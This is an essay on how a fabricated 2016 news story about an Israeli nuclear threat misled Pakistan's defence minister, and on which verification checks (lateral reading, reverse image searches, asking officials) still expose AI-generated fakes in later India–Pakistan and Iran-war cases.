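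The volume of false news could matter more than its realism. Lin, who helped run the 2017 meeting, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models let people with little expertise produce misleading text in enormous quantities. In 2016 Asif relied on a story from one obscure website. Someone with a language model could now publish many versions of such a story in several languages, and a minister who did search for confirmation would seem to find it.

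The events of 2016 unfolded over days, while a leader facing a possible missile attack would have minutes. A fake news story cannot make missiles appear on radar, and American officials would check a warning against classified sources. But Dumbacher notes that they would also look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news for context. An invented threat in those public statements or reports could make a missile test look like the start of an attack.

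AI also makes denials harder to believe. In June 2025 Dar said that his government had checked a video of President Trump urging Pakistan to stay out of the war and found that it was AI-generated. He also dismissed the Rezaei clip as a fabrication, although several news outlets had reported it as genuine. Outsiders could not easily tell whether he was exposing a fake or denying an awkward remark by a friendly government. Israel's denial in 2016 was easier to believe because the quotation was absurd. A government would find it much harder to disown a convincing video of its serving defence minister.

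## Which checks would have exposed the story, and which still work against AI fakes

Asif could have discovered that the AWD News story was false without knowing who ran the site. The easiest mistake to catch was the minister's name. AWD News attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon under a headline about an "Israeli Defense Minister", but Ya'alon had resigned in May and Avigdor Lieberman had held the post for more than six months. Asif, as Pakistan's defence minister, might have been expected to know this.

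Newspapers described the mistake differently. The New York Times report in The Irish Times said only that the story misidentified the minister. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, noticed that the first paragraph called Ya'alon a former minister, which contradicted the headline. The Jerusalem Post found that the article gave his correct title at first but called him the current minister further down. AWD News may have added "former" after the row began and missed the other places, but careless writing from the start would also explain the differences.

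AWD News also got Tariq Fatemi's title wrong, calling him a minister of state for foreign affairs when he was the prime minister's special assistant on foreign affairs. The error was small, because his post carried a minister of state's rank. Fatemi's supposed offer of Pakistani troops for Syria was a more useful clue for Asif, who as Pakistan's defence minister was one of the few people who would know at once whether it was true. If Asif read the whole article, he had good reason to think that half of it was invented, yet he trusted the other half. He may have seen only the headline or a summary.

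The bad English was a weaker clue than the coverage suggested. The headline has one clear mistake, "If Pakistan send", though The New York Times called it "typo-laden". Plenty of honest news sites publish in their writers' second language and make worse mistakes.

The site's other stories were much stronger evidence. AWD News had published "Clinton is staging a military coup against Trump" and a claim that King Abdullah of Jordan had murdered Queen Rania over an affair with Bono, the singer of U2. The American fact-checking site Snopes examined the murder claim in an article that CIMPLE, a database of fact-checks, dates to 26 June 2016, six months before Asif's tweet. The queen was still posting on social media, and AWD News had credited the Moscow Times with a quotation that Snopes could find only in copies of the AWD News story. Snopes described AWD News as a site "out of Berlin" and did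 not mention Iran, so a reader could learn that the site was unreliable long before anyone had worked out who was behind it.

The threat was also implausible because Israel has long kept silent about its arsenal. The Times of Israel called it "beyond unlikely" that the country would threaten Pakistan so openly. Governments sometimes break with their own policies, so this doesn't prove the story false, but if Israel had done so here, the threat would have been among the biggest news stories of the year.

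When the article appeared on Tuesday 20 December, a reader might have supposed that other newspapers had not caught up yet. But when Asif tweeted three days later, only AWD News and sites copying it had reported an Israeli nuclear threat, so the report was almost certainly invented. The Express Tribune wrote that the story "went viral on the internet", so Asif may have seen it in several places and taken the copies for confirmation. Searching for a few words of Ya'alon's quotation could also have turned up his original remark from 2013, which was about Russian missiles.

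### Asking someone else

Asif could have left these checks to others. Ali Sarwar Naqvi, a former Pakistani ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Financial Times that the tweet was "a very ill-thought statement without verification of the source", according to The Times of Israel. He added that "the foreign ministry should have been consulted". A senior official at the ministry made the same complaint.

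There was a good case for checking with the foreign ministry first. Someone there would probably have known who Israel's defence minister was. The ministry could have asked Fatemi whether he had offered any troops, and asked Israel about the story through the two countries' missions in Turkey. Someone who was not already angry would also have read the story. The Express Tribune thought Asif had acted hastily because the supposed threat came from Israel.

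Pakistani officials also had a recent warning about false stories. Shortly before the tweet, according to the same article, a false rumour spread that a senior army officer in line for an important post belonged to a religious minority. A well-known cleric believed it and released a video urging the authorities not to appoint the officer.

### Flaws in the item and facts outside it

Some of these checks are for flaws in the item itself, such as bad grammar or an odd layout. Others use outside sources to find out who else has reported the event, what the publisher's record is and what the supposed speaker's government says. Teachers of media literacy call this approach lateral reading, because the reader opens other pages alongside the original.

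AI has made flaws a much less useful sign of a fake. A language model would have corrected "send" to "sends" and would probably have named Lieberman as defence minister. Checking who holds an office requires an outside source, but it only catches careless forgers, and AI makes it easier to be careful. Layout was already a poor guide before image generators became good, because the people behind Endless Mayfly had been copying entire newspaper websites.

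A forger can make a convincing video of an Israeli minister, but he cannot easily get the Israeli government to confirm it or Reuters to report it. He can also publish many copies of the story, so a search for other coverage should count only outlets that have confirmed it independently.

Detection software also relies on flaws in the item, though it looks for traces of AI that people cannot see. Its results can vary a great deal from one tool to the next, as they did for a fake newspaper page in May 2025.

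### The Telegraph front page

On 10 May 2025, the day India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting, an image of a fake front page from Britain's Daily Telegraph began to circulate. Its headline was "Pakistan Air Force: The Undisputed King of the Skies". Five days later Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister and deputy prime minister, cited the page in the Senate.

Pakistani journalists confirmed that Ishaq Dar cited the fake page, which helps because Indian media and the Indian government gave the incident so much attention. Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* gives the timestamp of his remark in the recording of the session. "This is not just me saying this," Dar told senators, before quoting the headline as the Telegraph's words. The chamber applauded, according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News. Deccan Herald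 reported that the newspaper Dawn also called the page a fake. India's press office accused Pakistan of deliberately giving the image official credibility, but there is no sign that Dar knew it was false.

The page gave the newspaper's web address as "telegraph,cuk", spelled "Air Force" as "Aur Force", and showed the wrong price. The Pakistani site Soch Fact Check noticed that the crescent on the fighter jet was crooked and had no star beside it. But only someone who looked closely at the image could have caught these flaws, and Dar quoted just the headline. If an aide had given him the headline in a note, he would have had no image to inspect. Factly's *An AI-generated image is shared as a real news story* describes an uncropped version with jumbled and misspelled text, so cropping may have removed some of the evidence.

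AI-detection tools gave very different scores for the image. Schenk (2025), in *Fake Headline About 'Pakistan Air Force' Being 'Undisputed King Of The Skies'*, reported that Sightengine put the chance that AI had made it at only 4%, while Hive put it at 19.1%. Factly tried a third tool, Decopy AI, which gave it 100%. The fact-checkers may have uploaded different copies, and cropping or compression can affect a score. Still, a ministry aide who used only Sightengine would have been reassured, although the page misspelled "Air Force".

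These percentages are also easy to misread. They show how confident a tool is about one image, not how often the tool is right. To measure its accuracy, researchers have to test it on a large set of real and fake images whose origins they know, preferably including fakes from generators it was not trained on.

Checking sources outside the image gave a clear answer every time, and would have worked just as well on a flawless forgery. Schenk searched the Telegraph's website and Google News and found no such article. Factly and Geo Fact Check looked up the real edition of 10 May, which was available online and did not contain the story. The newspaper told the British charity Full Fact that the headline was not in its archives, according to the charity's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* (2025).

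Full Fact published its article on 15 May, the day Dar spoke, so he may not have been able to read it beforehand. But he had five days, two more than Asif had, in which somebody could have searched the newspaper's website.

Dar was much more careful a month later, when he dismissed the rumour of a Pakistani nuclear promise and the fake Trump clip. The Media Line reported that he told the Senate the foreign and information ministries were monitoring and fact-checking claims about the war between Israel and Iran. Pakistan may have improved its checking in the meantime, but it also had reason to dislike both of those claims, while the Telegraph page flattered it. If a ministry checks only the claims it wants to deny, it will miss fakes that its minister would like to repeat.

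### The altered Trump video

The closest recent parallel to the AWD News story is a video in which Trump appears to say that if Pakistan attacks India, he will "erase Pakistan and warn China". It appeared on Instagram on 1 May 2025, nine days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and six days before India responded with missile strikes. As in 2016, somebody had invented a threat to destroy Pakistan and attributed it to a nuclear-armed country, but this time the threat circulated during a real crisis between India and Pakistan.

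Fact-checkers exposed the Trump video within about a day. The Indian site BOOM published *Video Of Trump Supporting India Against Pakistan Is A Deepfake* (Chowdhury, 2025) on the afternoon of 2 May. Chowdhury first ran a reverse image search, which looks online for earlier copies of a video's frames, and found a speech Trump gave at the Economic Club of New York in September 2016. Chowdhury then checked a transcript of the speech, which didn't mention India or Pakistan. Someone had put a cloned voice over the old footage.

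Other fact-checkers reached the same result. Williams (2025), in *Trump did not threaten Pakistan during NY speech*, also checked transcripts of three later speeches Trump gave to the club. Schenk (2025), in *AI Clip Of Trump Saying He Will 'Erase Pakistan'*, searched Google News for the threat and found no results, although a real threat would very likely have made headlines around the world.

Detection tools did better on this video than on the newspaper page. Hive scored the video 98%, and most of the voice detectors Chowdhury tried also indicated a cloned voice, though some models had trouble because the audio was so short. Williams saw unnatural mouth movements and visual glitches around Trump's chin and collar. Checking outside sources led to the same conclusion.

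The reverse image search worked, and searching for Ya'alon's quotation could have worked in 2016, because both forgers had started from something real and public. Forgers still commonly do this. In 2026, during the American war with Iran, another video appeared to show Trump telling Pakistan to stay out of it. Geo Fact Check's *Video claiming to show Trump warning Pakistan over US-Iran tensions* traced the footage to a press conference with Elon Musk in May 2025.

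A reverse image search can't find the original of a video that AI generated from scratch, because there isn't one. Soch Fact Check ran a search on the Telegraph page and found only other posts of the same fake, going back to 11 May. Finding an older original is therefore strong evidence of a fake, but failing to find one doesn't show that the material is genuine.

### The burning aircraft carrier

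The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and videos soon spread supposedly showing the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire after an Iranian missile strike. By 1 March, Duke (2026) had debunked one of them in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*. The footage appeared to come from the video game Arma 3, and someone had already posted it with a similar false claim in June 2025. American officials said on 1 March that no Iranian missile had come close to the ship.

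A second clip had to be examined more closely. In *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln*, Tuquero compared it with news agency photographs of the carrier. The real deck has empty space on both sides of the painted runway lines, while the deck in the clip had none on one side, and there was no damage that could explain the difference. This check may not work for long, since a better generator could get the deck right. An expert told PolitiFact that even experienced people were finding fakes harder to identify.

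The footage apparently worried Trump too. On 16 March he said he had called a general to ask why the carrier looked as if it was burning, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). By Trump's account, the general replied, "No, it's not burning down." It is unclear when Trump made the call or which video he had seen. Asif had skipped this step of asking someone who would know, and it would have worked however realistic the video was.

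Trump's question was easier to answer than Asif's because, like Dar in June 2025, he was asking about his own side. But the American military had a reason to deny damage to one of its carriers, so a sceptic might not have accepted its statement alone. Duke's discovery that the first clip was older than the war could be accepted without trusting either side's account.

### When the outside checks go wrong

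Leaders can also dismiss real footage as fake. The day before Trump described his call to the general, he claimed that Iran had shown "kamikaze boats" that did not exist. But StratNews Global reported that Reuters had verified images from the Iraqi port of Basra that appeared to show Iranian boats loaded with explosives. In a nuclear crisis, this mistake could be as serious as believing a fake, because a government might ignore a genuine warning or offer to back down. Ministers therefore need to look for evidence that an item is real as well as evidence that it is fake.

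Asking a chatbot is not a good substitute. During the same war, BBC Verify found that Grok, the chatbot on X, was calling AI-generated videos genuine. Grok and Google's Gemini also misidentified a real photograph of a mass burial after a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Gemini placed it in Turkey after the 2023 earthquakes, and Grok placed it in Jakarta during the COVID-19 pandemic. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot's confident answer is useful only if it leads to a source the reader can open.

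Hackers can also get into official channels, as they reportedly did in Qatar in 2017. In November 2026, Daily Pakistan's *Nuclear War Scare grips Russia, Ukraine as Hackers push Fake Emergency Alerts* reported that false warnings of nuclear attack had caused alarm, and that Russia and Ukraine had both reported large cyberattacks on their emergency alert systems. Anyone who checked such a warning against the official alert system would have been relying on a system that hackers were attacking.

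The best protection against this is a second channel that the hackers are unlikely to control, such as a call to an official whose number the caller already has. Pakistan and Israel would have to set up such a contact in advance, perhaps through a government that both trust.
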